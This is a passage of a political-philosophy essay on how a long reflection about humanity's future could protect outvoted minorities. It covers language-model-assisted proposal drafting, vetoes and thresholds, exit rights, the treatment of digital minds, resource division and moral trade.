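A mixed scheme would use predictions to find promising proposals and let living people decide whether to adopt them. Revel and Pénigaud describe Generative Social Choice, a method by Fish and colleagues that could find the proposals. Participants write down their opinions. A language model drafts a statement meant to satisfy a group of a certain size, then predicts how each participant would rate it. The method sets aside the people the statement satisfies and repeats the process for everyone else. With 1,000 participants and five statements, any group of 200 with similar enough views is guaranteed some representation if the predictions are accurate.

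Participants liked statements that a language model wrote in one attempt about as much as those from the more elaborate method. An assembly may therefore be unable to tell from approval alone whether a proposal has left a group out, so it would need to examine the proposals before any vote.

Revel and Pénigaud would use the results of such tools to guide decisions, but would not treat them as binding. Ratification fits this approach well because it supplies the consent that a prediction lacks and lets people contest the prediction. It also tests the system. If the system predicted that 80% of people would support a proposal after deliberating, and only 55% then voted for it, either the models were wrong or the deliberation went badly, and irreversible action would be unwise in both cases.

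The scheme would still give a lot of power to whoever ran the models, because many proposals might pass a vote and the operators could put forward the one they preferred. Several independent teams should therefore make proposals, and citizens should be able to add their own. Organisers should also keep the predicted support secret until after the vote. Someone who hears that a wiser version of herself would vote yes may stop thinking about the question, or vote no out of annoyance.

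A drawback of ratification is that the voters have not gone through the learning and reflection that the extrapolation assumes. The ancient Greeks would probably have voted down a correct prediction that their descendants would despise slavery. Yudkowsky's view that it should be easier to prevent things than to make them happen suggests a partial remedy. If people were predicted to regret an irreversible proposal, the assembly could be required to delay it and answer the warning in public, but no prediction could put a proposal into effect without a vote.

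This would not help beings who are already suffering and need something to change. They can't vote, so their proxies would have to use the predictions as evidence to persuade those who can. Among the voters, the people whose views the models predicted worst would often be a minority, and a simple majority could ratify a proposal that suited almost everyone else.

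## Protecting minorities from a majority verdict

Suppose 60% of voters ratify a verdict to end ageing for everyone born from now on. The other 40% believe that life would lose much of its meaning without natural death. They argued against the verdict and lost the vote, but they intend to stay.

Someone who loses a vote on taxes usually loses money, which a later government can give back, and she will probably win some other vote. People who wanted to keep a world in which everybody grows old have lost on the question that matters most to them, and money can't compensate them for what they think humanity has given up. After a few centuries, hardly anyone will remember that world, so there may never be a majority for restoring it.

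### How a bloc can win every vote

A persistent minority is a group that always loses when its society votes. Suppose 100 people vote on ten measures, and 60 form a bloc that always votes together while the other 40 always vote against it. The bloc wins all ten votes by 60 to 40. If everyone had taken sides by tossing a coin, any given person's chance of losing all ten would be less than 1 in 1,000. If the bloc decides its position by an internal majority vote and all its members follow it, 31 people, a minority of the 100, can decide every measure.

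The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the problem of a minority that always loses votes from majority tyranny. The majority may try to treat the minority well, but the two never agree on what that means, as has happened with indigenous peoples in some developed societies. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a group that always loses is publicly treated as inferior, which weakens democracy's authority over it. If he is right, a verdict that passes by 60 to 40 has less authority when the same 40% have lost every earlier vote.

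Theorists disagree about what members of a persistently outvoted minority lack. Ingham and Kolodny, in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (2023), imagine 2,000,001 white voters who support white supremacy in one referendum after another, while 1,000,000 Black voters oppose it. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), holds that each member of the majority has more power because others are disposed to act with him. Ingham and Kolodny reply that a white voter who changed sides would lose. They compare each white voter to a man who prays for rain only when it is forecast, and who has no power over the weather even though rain usually follows his prayers.

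If Abizadeh is right, the remedy is to give the minority more power, which is part of why he defends federalism. If the complaint is instead about what the majority does with its victories, limits on those actions matter more.

Two voting methods would let the minority win on some questions. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) proposes drawing one ballot at random to decide each question, which would let the minority win about four times in ten. If each person instead had ten votes to distribute across the measures, the minority could put 100 votes on each of four measures and beat a majority that spread its votes evenly. Neither method offers much protection when people vote once on a whole verdict.

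### Disagreement after honest reflection

The majority might say that anyone who still disagrees after long deliberation must be mistaken. Condorcet's jury theorem, if its conditions hold, supports this claim and gives the minority a strong reason to change its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a worry about the theorem, because the theorem seems to require "obedience of thought" as well as obedience to the law. Scientists who learn that most of their colleagues disagree with them may pause, but they don't normally conclude that they themselves are wrong.

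In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that people who reason well under free institutions will continue to hold different religions and philosophies. He called this reasonable pluralism. The evidence on hard questions is complex, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because of their experience of life. A nurse who has watched hundreds of people die slowly and a monk who has spent forty years preparing for death could both think carefully about ageing and reach opposite conclusions, even if one of them is right.

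Rawls also thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society committed to one such philosophy. If he was right, near-unanimity about the meaning of death would be a reason to check whether people had felt free to disagree. Ord's hope for a lasting consensus would also be more realistic for a few broad principles than for a complete account of the good life.

More reflection could even increase disagreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases today. With enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Correcting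 factual errors would not make the two agree. Forethought thinks convergence is more likely if there are moral facts, but even then people may not be motivated to act on them.

Rawls's solution was to base a society's fundamental laws on principles that people with different philosophies could all accept for their own reasons. The verdict on ageing would probably fail that test. Christiano objects that asking people to set aside some of what they believe imposes on them just as much as governing them by reasons they reject. Reasonable pluralism means that the dissenters may have reasoned as well as anyone else, but it doesn't settle which side should give way.

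### What dissenters do for the majority

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the majority harms itself by silencing dissent. The rejected opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and hold it as a prejudice. Mill thought the majority should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, because a summary by someone who disagrees will be weaker.

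The first of these reasons is stronger when a verdict has many parts. If a majority is 95% confident in each of 20 independent conclusions, it should be only about 36% confident that all 20 are correct. The dissenters probably disagree with some of the wrong ones, though nobody knows which. If their tradition disappears, the people most likely to notice those errors may disappear too.

Mill disapproved of polygamy among the Mormons of Utah, but his principles led him to oppose sending outsiders to stamp it out by force. Forethought describes how the church's president, under intense pressure from the federal government, announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against plural marriage, and how most Mormons now disapprove of it. There are good objections to polygamy, especially on behalf of the women in such marriages. But the change shows that pressure can alter what people sincerely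 believe, so if the dissenters' grandchildren came to agree with a verdict, that would be weak evidence that it was right.

### If the verdict is correct

Suppose the verdict also condemns farming animals for food, and that this part is correct. A dissenting community keeps a million pigs in sheds. If the majority leaves the community alone, it protects the farmers' way of life but lets the pigs go on suffering, however sincere the farmers are. A majority that could easily stop this and chose not to would share some of the blame, as would a government that let one province keep slaves.

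This is the strongest reason to limit toleration, and history supports it. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2025) cites the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg's observation that restrictions on majorities have often benefited powerful groups, including slaveholders in the American South. John C. Calhoun, who developed the best-known American theory of a minority veto, was a senator defending the slave states.

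A follower of Mill can answer that a mistaken majority feels as certain as a correct one. But Mill thought governments could act on a disputed belief as long as everyone remained free to challenge it. A majority could therefore close the pig farms while the farmers kept the right to publish, teach their children the old arguments and campaign to reopen the question. People who refused treatment for ageing could keep refusing it for themselves.

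Letting dissenters live as they choose unless they harm others still leaves the majority to decide who counts as a victim. Dissenters might keep digital servants and deny that the servants feel anything, or refuse to let a child have a treatment for ageing. In such cases, it helps to compare the two possible mistakes. Wrongly banning pig farming would take away a livelihood that the farmers' successors could take up again, whereas pigs that suffered and died because farming was wrongly allowed can't be compensated. This favours the ban, provided that a later majority can repeal it.

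Sometimes a minority opposes a verdict to protect others from harm. If the majority votes to create digital servants, exempting the minority from using them does nothing for the servants. To protect them, the minority needs some power over the verdict itself.

### Rights that a majority cannot vote away

Levitsky and Ziblatt would bar majorities from overriding individual liberties, such as freedom of conscience and speech, or the democratic process. They think majorities should otherwise be able to win elections and pass ordinary laws. Entrenching these rights would let the 40% speak, worship and organise without first winning a vote.

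Hungary shows how a majority can get around such protections. Fidesz won about 53% of the vote in 2010, but the electoral system gave it more than two-thirds of the seats. It used that majority to pass a new constitution, pack the constitutional court and change the election laws in its own favour. Levitsky and Ziblatt mention the safeguard of requiring approval from two successive parliaments, which would at least have forced Fidesz to face the voters before completing these changes.

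Bostrom and Shulman suggest that exact copies of digital minds could entrench a constitution permanently, and that they could enforce tyranny as easily as minority rights. A permanent right to criticise the verdict would be fairly safe, but a permanent right to keep pigs or to own digital minds could preserve a terrible mistake. This is a good reason to entrench people's ability to object and organise, and to leave most particular practices open to revision.

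But a list of rights prejudges part of the verdict. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that people will always dispute which liberties deserve protection. The organisers would still need a short provisional list before the deliberation began, because participants can't argue freely about freedom of speech unless they already have it.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of not deciding

Another way to protect the minority is to make a verdict harder to pass. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that this is a mistake in ordinary politics, because majority rule gives the worst-off minority the best chance of overturning a decision it dislikes. This is a serious argument when people can repeal a law, but it doesn't apply to a verdict that nobody can reverse. Majority rule also does little to protect a minority facing a bloc that never splits.

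The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how to choose a voting threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which votes she will lose. Requiring more people to agree makes it less likely that others will impose decisions that hurt her. It also means that agreement takes more time and effort, and that some worthwhile agreements never happen. These losses rise steeply near unanimity. The best rule for her minimises the sum of these losses and the expected harm from decisions imposed on her.

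Suppose *K* out of 100 people must agree before the group can act, and the total cost is

$$a(100-K)+\frac{b}{101-K}.$$

The first term is the cost of being outvoted, which falls to zero when everyone must agree. The second is the cost of reaching a decision or failing to. The formula is only an illustration, but its two terms have roughly the shapes Buchanan and Tullock describe. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1,000, the best threshold is 69 people. If being outvoted becomes ten times as costly, the best threshold rises to 91. If deadlock also becomes ten times as costly, it falls back to 69. High stakes therefore justify a higher threshold only when a bad decision would be worse than no decision.

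Reaching a decision gets harder near unanimity because each person can demand a lot in return for her consent. With a lower threshold, the others can seek consent from somebody more reasonable instead. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block a change to the zoning rules. Getting the consent of 80% is much easier than getting everybody's, since no single owner can hold out for the whole profit from the change.

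Holdouts who want a better deal will eventually consent if the others offer them enough, but someone who thinks the verdict is a sin may refuse any offer. Some people may only pretend to have such objections. Forethought describes a person who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. A veto would make this kind of extortion easier, because she could block a law against cruelty until the animals' defenders met her demands.

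Poland–Lithuania had a rule of this kind, the *liberum veto*. A single deputy could end a session of parliament by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. In 1652 Władysław Siciński became the first deputy to break up parliament on his own. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. Foreign governments bribed deputies to use the veto, and Russia later insisted on preserving it because it kept Poland–Lithuania weak. A new constitution abolished it in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

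The veto wasn't the only cause of this collapse, and nobles sometimes avoided it by forming special parliaments that decided by majority. But the case shows that when a single delegate can veto a decision, outsiders who gain from deadlock need to bribe or frighten only one person. This would be much harder if blocking a verdict took a third of the delegates, although a minority of 20% would then have no protection unless it found allies.

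### What counts as doing nothing

A veto benefits whichever side prefers the default, meaning the arrangement that continues when no proposal passes. Suppose 95 of 100 delegates want to forbid private launches of self-copying probes to other stars, and five disagree. If such launches are legal until the assembly forbids them, a veto lets the five keep them legal. If they are illegal until the assembly permits them, the 95 already have what they want, and a veto doesn't help the five.

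Buchanan and Tullock say that unanimity removes the cost that other people's collective decisions impose on a person, because nobody would agree to a decision that harmed her. This argument leaves out harm from inaction, although in *The Rule of Unanimity* they recognise that failing to act together when everyone could benefit is also a cost. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) goes further and argues that a universal right of consent is impossible. If one delegate refuses to allow the launches and another refuses to forbid them, one of them will have to live with an outcome she never accepted.

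It may be impossible to recall a probe once it has left, so doing nothing can be as irreversible as any verdict. The assembly could respond with a temporary ban, but waiting also harms people. If the treatment for ageing works and only newborns can have it, each year of delay leaves about 130 million more people to grow old. Those who think natural death is valuable would see that delay as a benefit, so no default is neutral between the two groups.

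A reasonable compromise would let a simple majority choose temporary arrangements and require a much larger majority for permanent ones. A temporary arrangement would expire after, say, twenty years unless another vote renewed it. The majority could then stop the probes while the minority kept the ban from becoming permanent. For ageing, the assembly could allow the treatment without requiring it. This compromise would be better than giving a veto to whoever prefers the present situation, but it has a bias too, because a majority could make a temporary rule effectively permanent by repeatedly renewing it.

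### Seats and schools for dissenters

Reserved seats help groups that might otherwise have nobody in the assembly, as can happen to small groups when members are chosen by lot. But they don't help a persistent minority that already has its fair share, because the 40% could hold 40% of the seats and still lose every vote.

Giving a minority extra seats can let it overrule the majority. When democracy returned to Chile, the constitution left by General Pinochet's government reserved nine Senate seats for appointed members. The centre-left coalition won 55% of the vote and 22 of the 39 elected seats. The nine appointed senators sided with the other 17 elected senators, giving the side that lost the election a majority of 26 to 22. Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that such concessions can persuade powerful people to accept democracy, but doubt that democracies need them permanently.

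A less familiar protection is a duty to keep dissenting traditions alive. The majority could fund their schools and archives, give them time to reply whenever the assembly reviewed the verdict, and require the assembly to answer their best arguments. For example, the assembly might reopen the question of ageing every thirty years and hear evidence from people who had grown old naturally. An archive alone would be a poor substitute, because it could preserve a tradition's books but would leave nobody who had lived by them to point out what the summaries had missed.

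Public funding carries a risk, because an official who pays dissenters may favour those who cause the least trouble. Several independent funders would reduce this risk. The duty to preserve dissent can't require anyone to become a dissenter, so a tradition may die out because children raised in it find it unconvincing. The duty also can't include preserving practices that victimise people. For example, a society can study the arguments for slavery while banning slavery.

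### Which communities qualify

Everyone should have ordinary liberties, whether or not they belong to a recognised community. Special powers such as vetoes are different, because each additional veto makes agreement harder. If 50 communities each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a proposal, it would pass only about 8% of the time. People would also have a reason to found new communities just to get a veto.

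The organisers could give the power to delay a verdict only to communities that existed before the deliberation began and whose way of life the verdict would seriously change. They would have to accept evidence other than written doctrine, or they would favour organised religions over people who have lived by unwritten customs for centuries. The requirement that a community existed beforehand is harder to defend. It makes fraud more difficult, but it also excludes sincere people who discovered their objection by taking part. A large enough group of individual delegates should therefore be able to demand a delay too.

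Some religious communities may refuse to take part, perhaps because they believe that God has already revealed how people should live and that treating the matter as open is disobedience. Others might take part but only allow reflection that starts from their scriptures. Forethought expects many people to restrict their reflection in similar ways, and not only for religious reasons. Bostrom and Shulman add that if AI systems conclude that a religion's factual claims are false, believers may demand systems designed to agree with them.

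The argument that people who won't listen to anyone else have no right to special protection has some force when they want power over others. A community that rejected all criticism and also held a veto could stop the deliberation without giving a reason outsiders could examine. It should have to explain its objection before it can delay a verdict, although testimony about what the change would do to its members should be enough.

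Refusing to deliberate doesn't harm anyone by itself, and the verdict would bind those who refuse as much as everyone else. They should keep the same freedom of conscience and the same vote, whether or not they use them. Mill's argument also applies to people who never argue. If members of a community that rejects a treatment for ageing lead unusually good lives, the majority could learn from them even if they never explain their theology.

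Whether a minority can be protected depends more on how much it wants from others than on how open-minded it is. Forethought suggests that people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way while people with more demanding ideals used other galaxies, and both could get nearly everything they wanted. A religious order that asks only for a valley and some quiet is even easier to satisfy. An order that believes everybody must obey its law can't get what it wants while anyone else is free to refuse. The majority can protect its right to worship and preach, but can't protect its claim to rule other people.

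## The right to leave, and what those who leave may take

The 40% who lost the vote on ageing might prefer a world of their own to protection in somebody else's. An exit right is the right of a person or community to leave an arrangement and live by other values. A person with this right can leave without anyone's permission, and some other place will take her in. A community with this right can withdraw as a group, keep its own rules and raise its children by them. The two rights can conflict, because a community that has left may try to stop its own members from leaving.

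### How leaving affects arguing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money covered the lost income.

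A long reflection could suffer in the same way. If opponents of a draft verdict left for another planet before the vote, the draft would pass more easily, and the majority would lose the critics most likely to find its mistakes. But the possibility of leaving can also make others listen. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because loyal members speak up first, while everyone knows they might still leave.

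In a later essay on East Germany, Hirschman described exit and voice working together. For decades, emigration to the West had removed many people who might have led an opposition. But in 1989, the sight of thousands escaping through Hungary helped bring others onto the streets, some chanting that they were staying.

A threat to leave gives people influence only if others want them to stay. A majority might concede a lot to keep its best engineers but welcome the departure of dissenters it finds tiresome. The organisers of a long reflection could limit both this unequal bargaining power and the loss of dissenting views by allowing permanent departures only after the verdict, and by letting people who planned to leave speak until then. It is less clear that they should vote on rules they will never live under, but they would need a say in the terms of their departure.

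Leaving does not resolve every grievance. Hirschman pointed out that a parent who moves her child to a private school still has to live among people whom the state school has taught badly. Similarly, someone who objected to the majority's use of digital servants would not help the servants by leaving or by being excused from using them.

### A world of separate communities

Robert Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an argument that no single society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. He asks the reader to imagine that anyone can create a world and fill it with anyone she likes, but that every inhabitant can leave and create another. A tyrant's world would empty at once, and the only worlds to last would be those whose members could not find a better one that would accept them.

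Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposes the nearest practical equivalent, a "framework for utopia" in which a minimal state lets people found whatever communities they like. A community may impose rules that the state may not, such as banning private property or requiring everyone to attend church, because its members chose to join. The state stops communities from attacking one another, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick recognises that someone who leaves might owe something, for example if her community had paid for her education on the understanding that she would use it there. He also thinks that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist.

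The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks less of communities in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He starts from freedom of conscience and pictures society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. A community may not hold people against their will, but it need not teach them about other ways of life or help them pay to leave. In his view, having a lot to lose by leaving affects a person's decision but does not make her less free to decide. He accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, including children, but thinks a central power strong enough to correct them all would be more dangerous.

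The blogger Scott Alexander's version, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), is closer to Nozick's. In it, anyone with enough followers can found a society on an empty island. A central government prevents wars, deals with pollution and other harms that spread between islands, and makes sure children hear about the other islands and can leave.

An archipelago appeals to people who are unsure about values because it lets them try several answers at once. If one community abolishes ageing and another does not, later generations can compare actual lives instead of predictions. Nozick expected people to learn from which communities kept their members, but staying is evidence in a community's favour only to the extent that members are able to leave.

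### Members who cannot realistically leave

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people who most need a right to leave are often the least able to use it. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she described communities in which girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early that their role is to obey. A woman with four children, no money and no friends outside may be legally free to leave but have no means of doing so. She may also find leaving unthinkable because she would lose everyone she loves.

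In an earlier book, Okin applied Hirschman's ideas to marriage, arguing that the spouse who would lose less from a divorce has more say at home. Similarly, in a community that men can leave easily and women can't, a merely formal right to exit strengthens the men's position, because only their threat to leave is believable. Okin thought a liberal state should defend women's basic rights inside the group even if they could realistically leave, because a woman should not have to give up her family and religion to be treated as an equal.

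Kukathas's fear of central power deserves more weight in a civilization-wide settlement than in a single country, because nobody could emigrate from an authority that governed every community. But his minimum is too low for communities that last, because the founders' descendants are born into them without choosing to join.

The dispute about ageing shows a limit to all these proposals. Suppose the treatment works only on newborns. A girl born into the community that believes in natural death could learn about the alternatives, receive a generous sum at eighteen and leave, but by then it would be too late for the treatment. If she could stop the treatment as an adult, giving it to her at birth would let her choose later whether to age. Her parents might reply that growing up without ageing would destroy the outlook they hoped to pass on. They may be right, but the choice affects her life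 far more than theirs.

Minds inside a community's own computers would be in the weakest position. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds without anyone outside noticing, and they suggest something like child protective services. Such a mind may not know that an outside world exists. Faster minds would also need more frequent inspections. If minds ran 1,000 times faster than human brains, a yearly inspection would come once every 1,000 years of their lives.

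Moving such a mind to safety is quick but has complications. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive a transfer from one computer to another. But the transfer works by copying, so if the community keeps the original running, somebody with the same wish to leave remains behind. The community might also complain of theft. Bostrom and Shulman note that copies of a mind might earn their living from the knowledge they contain, and that society might have to restrict what each copy can sell. Such a rule could turn a mind's own skills into grounds for keeping her. Nozick's example of the unpaid education suggests a better rule, under which a leaver may owe money but nobody may detain her until she pays.

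A community could also design members who never want to leave. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that a future dictator would not need to watch citizens who had been made to endorse the regime. Such a community could advertise every alternative and let anyone leave, but nobody would go. It would score highly on any test of freedom based on exit, so outsiders would have to ask how its members' preferences were formed.

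### Harm to everyone else

A community can also endanger people who never joined it. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent communities has a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing an engineered disease or an AI system that destroys the rest. The chance that at least one of them does so within a century is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095,$$

or almost 10%. With 10,000 such communities it would be about 63%. Every new island adds a little to the danger, even if its people are as careful as everyone else.

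Distance would reduce some of these dangers. A disease would not spread between stars unless someone carried it, but a self-copying probe could travel between them on its own. The central authority would therefore need to inspect laboratories and computers, which is much more than Nozick, Kukathas or Alexander had in mind. Its inspectors could abuse that access, and people would have nowhere to escape them. That risk is a good reason to define the authority's powers narrowly and divide them among several bodies, but the authority could not be as weak as the archipelago's supporters would like.

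### What a leaver can take with her

In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada decided a case about men whom a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled for joining another church. The Hutterites are a Christian group who own everything in common. The men asked for a share of the colony's assets, but they had agreed to its rules, and the court gave them nothing. Other members who were having doubts could see that they too might leave with nothing.

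Nozick held that people may take things nobody owns only if this leaves others no worse off than if the things had stayed free for all to use. For example, somebody who finds the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes for the water. In space, this rule would protect people very little. A community that seized a thousand galaxies and sold a few of their products cheaply might leave everybody better off than if nobody had gone there, while keeping almost everything for itself.

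Those who leave therefore need a rule for dividing resources, and each obvious rule rewards a different kind of manipulation. Suppose farmers, monks and uploads form three communities of a million members each, with 90 planets to divide among them.

Suppose 90 planets are divided among three communities made up of about a million uploads, a million farmers and a million monks. Equal division per person gives each community 30 planets. If every upload copies itself once, the uploads get 45 planets and the other two communities get 22.5 each. After ten doublings there are about a billion uploads, and the other two communities each get less than a tenth of a planet. Equal division by community removes this reward for growth, since each community gets 30 planets however many members it has. But if the uploads split into ten communities, they get 75 of the 90 planets.

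Division by need can mean two things. If it means giving everyone the same standard of living, those who need more resources to reach that standard get more. Suppose a human needs 120 times as many resources as an upload, the ratio in the earlier example about energy. The farmers and monks would then get about 45 planets each and the uploads about a third of a planet. A community could increase its share by having more children or by acquiring needs that take more resources to meet. If division by need instead means putting resources where they do the most good, nearly everything goes to the uploads. Shulman and Bostrom describe both problems for a universal basic income. Equal payments to a fast-growing digital population would fall below what a human needs to survive, while payments based on benefit would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

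One remedy is to fix the shares according to who was alive on a date that has already passed. Nobody could then gain by copying themselves, and a community that grew would have to divide its own share among more people. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom mention that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes, parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child. Under either rule, splitting a community would gain nothing. With a fixed date, however, children of fast-growing communities would start life poor because of choices they did not make. Everything would also already be taken from the start for animals, and for digital minds that people recognised only later, so the organisers should hold a large part in reserve.

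If shares belonged to individuals, each person could take hers when she left. Members of a community like the Hutterites could still pool their shares, except for a minimum that nobody could sign away. The community might reasonably ask for notice, since it may have used her share to build a school. Having a share she could take with her would help Okin's mother of four more than any declaration of rights, and it would give the elders a reason to listen to her before she left.

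### Why one part in ten thousand might be enough

Bostrom and Shulman's split of 99.99% for digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans could nearly satisfy both sides because they value extra resources differently. A total utilitarian has constant returns, meaning that twice the resources can support twice as many happy minds and are therefore twice as good. Most humans have diminishing returns. A second house is worth less to a family than the first, and a second galaxy would probably make hardly any difference. Suppose the value to humans of a share *s* of all resources is

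$$u(s)=\frac{s}{s+0.00001}.$$

On this invented curve, having 0.001% of everything is worth half as much as having all of it. The table compares this view with those of a total utilitarian, who considers anything humans receive practically wasted, and a human who also has constant returns. Each figure is a percentage of the value of the best possible outcome under that view.

| Share for humans | Human with diminishing returns | Total utilitarian | Human with constant returns |
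|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 44% | 99.9992% | 0.0008% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

The result doesn't depend much on the exact curve. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to humans, and that the total is 10<sup>30</sup> times what they have now. Going from the present to 0.01% of the total takes 26 of the 30 tenfold increases, so it is worth about 87% as much as getting everything.

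In the last column, both sides have constant returns, and the bargain fails. The two percentages always add up to 100, so one side can gain only what the other loses. A coin toss for the whole universe would give each side an average of 50%, the same as an equal split. The parties might still prefer to split, to avoid a war or an unlucky toss, but no division could nearly satisfy both.

People may not always value each additional resource less than the last. Forethought points out that someone could, without contradiction, think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies as a collector wants coins. Once people are millions of times richer than today, they will already have enough of whatever they tire of quickly, and their remaining desires may be for things they always want more of. If so, people who would accept a 0.01% share of the galaxies today might reject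 it when the time came to divide them.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest three minimum shares and admit that the case gets weaker with each one. Everybody should get at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming something more than human. Everybody should also have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no aliens have a claim to them. The humans who already exist should together control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10%.

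One quadrillionth of everything for each of eight billion people adds up to 0.0008%. If an equal share for each of ten billion people were a thousand galaxies, as MacAskill once supposed, a quadrillionth of the total would be a hundredth of a galaxy, or roughly a billion stars. Most people would find that ample. The third minimum is a thousand times the human share in the 99.99% example, so a total utilitarian would give up far more for it, while a human with diminishing returns to resources would hardly notice the improvement. It would mainly serve as insurance, in case humans turned out to want much more than they expect.

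Shulman and Bostrom say that writing down such a split is easier than keeping the larger party from trampling on the smaller one afterwards. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who are committed to the bargain. Humans would then depend on having designed these minds correctly, and on the minds designing their own successors with equal care.

### Trading between values

Fixed shares can leave everyone wanting something that someone else has. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. She offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth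 a small inconvenience, and both believe the deal makes the world better.

People can trade even when they oppose each other on an issue. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both admire. Such a trade requires only that each side prefers the result to having no deal.

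Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the idea to whole civilizations in *Convergence and Compromise*, which Forethought published in 2025. Some groups may want places near the Sun while others don't care where their resources are, and some may want goods soon while others will happily wait a billion years. Two groups may even be able to use the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both, and each group might value that more than having half the resources to itself. If most people care little about digital minds but treating them well is cheap, a minority that does care could pay the majority to treat them well.

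The digital minds would not be parties to that deal, and what they got would depend on how much their sympathisers could afford and on who had to pay. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Parliament gave £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment made abolition easier to pass, but it treated ownership of human beings as something the owners were entitled to sell. Trade improves on a starting point without making it fair, so the minimum protections have to be in place before any trading begins.

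Trade also achieves much less when both views have constant returns. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Because no act of worship can honour both gods, neither has much to offer the other. Claudia, who cares about the environment, could probably make a better deal with either of them, although her values look much less like theirs.

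The best time to trade may be early. A woman who mainly wants a good life for her family would gladly give up her claim to a thousand distant galaxies today for a guarantee of that life. Once she has it, more galaxies may be all that is left for her to want. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, which makes it easier to agree on terms that are fair to every view. But an early bargain would commit people before they had reflected. A sensible compromise would be to agree now on modest guarantees for everyone, which people with most views could accept, and to divide the rest later.

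### When a bargain becomes a threat

People who can bargain over what others care about can also extort them, for example by threatening to mistreat animals they care nothing about themselves. Forethought calculates how much damage such threats could do if carried out. Suppose 1% of all resources go into making the world as bad as possible by someone else's standards. If good and bad weigh equally, 99 units of good minus 1 of bad leaves 98, a loss of only 2%. If bad weighs 100 times as much, the total is 99 minus 100, or -1, and the future is worse than nothing.

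Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People who care deeply about others are good targets for threats and less likely to make them, so over many rounds of bargaining they could lose most of their resources to people who care about less.

A law against threats would need to distinguish them from trades. One test is what the person would have done with nobody to bargain with. Paul would have gone on eating meat, so Victoria is paying him for a real change. If he had started eating meat to be paid for stopping, he would be extorting money from her. But only Paul may know why he eats meat, and a community negotiating over galaxies would have a strong reason to lie. Forethought doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

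Exit makes threats harder to prevent, because a community beyond the reach of inspectors could threaten to fill its computers with suffering minds and nobody could stop it. A community should therefore be allowed to leave only if it promises not to make such threats and there is some way to enforce that promise.

### Departures that cannot be undone

Enforcement becomes much harder between stars. Suppose a community settles ten light years away and starts abusing its members. A report would take ten years to reach Earth, and a rescue ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another hundred to arrive. A member who left by a similar ship would also travel for a century, though an upload could send herself as a signal in ten years if someone at the other end agreed to receive her. The rescuers might also fail, because *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that star systems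 may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles one first could hold it indefinitely.

The first division of space would then shape every later one, and it could happen quickly. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in minutes or hours. If space belonged to whoever arrived first, one well-equipped community could take nearly all of it. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

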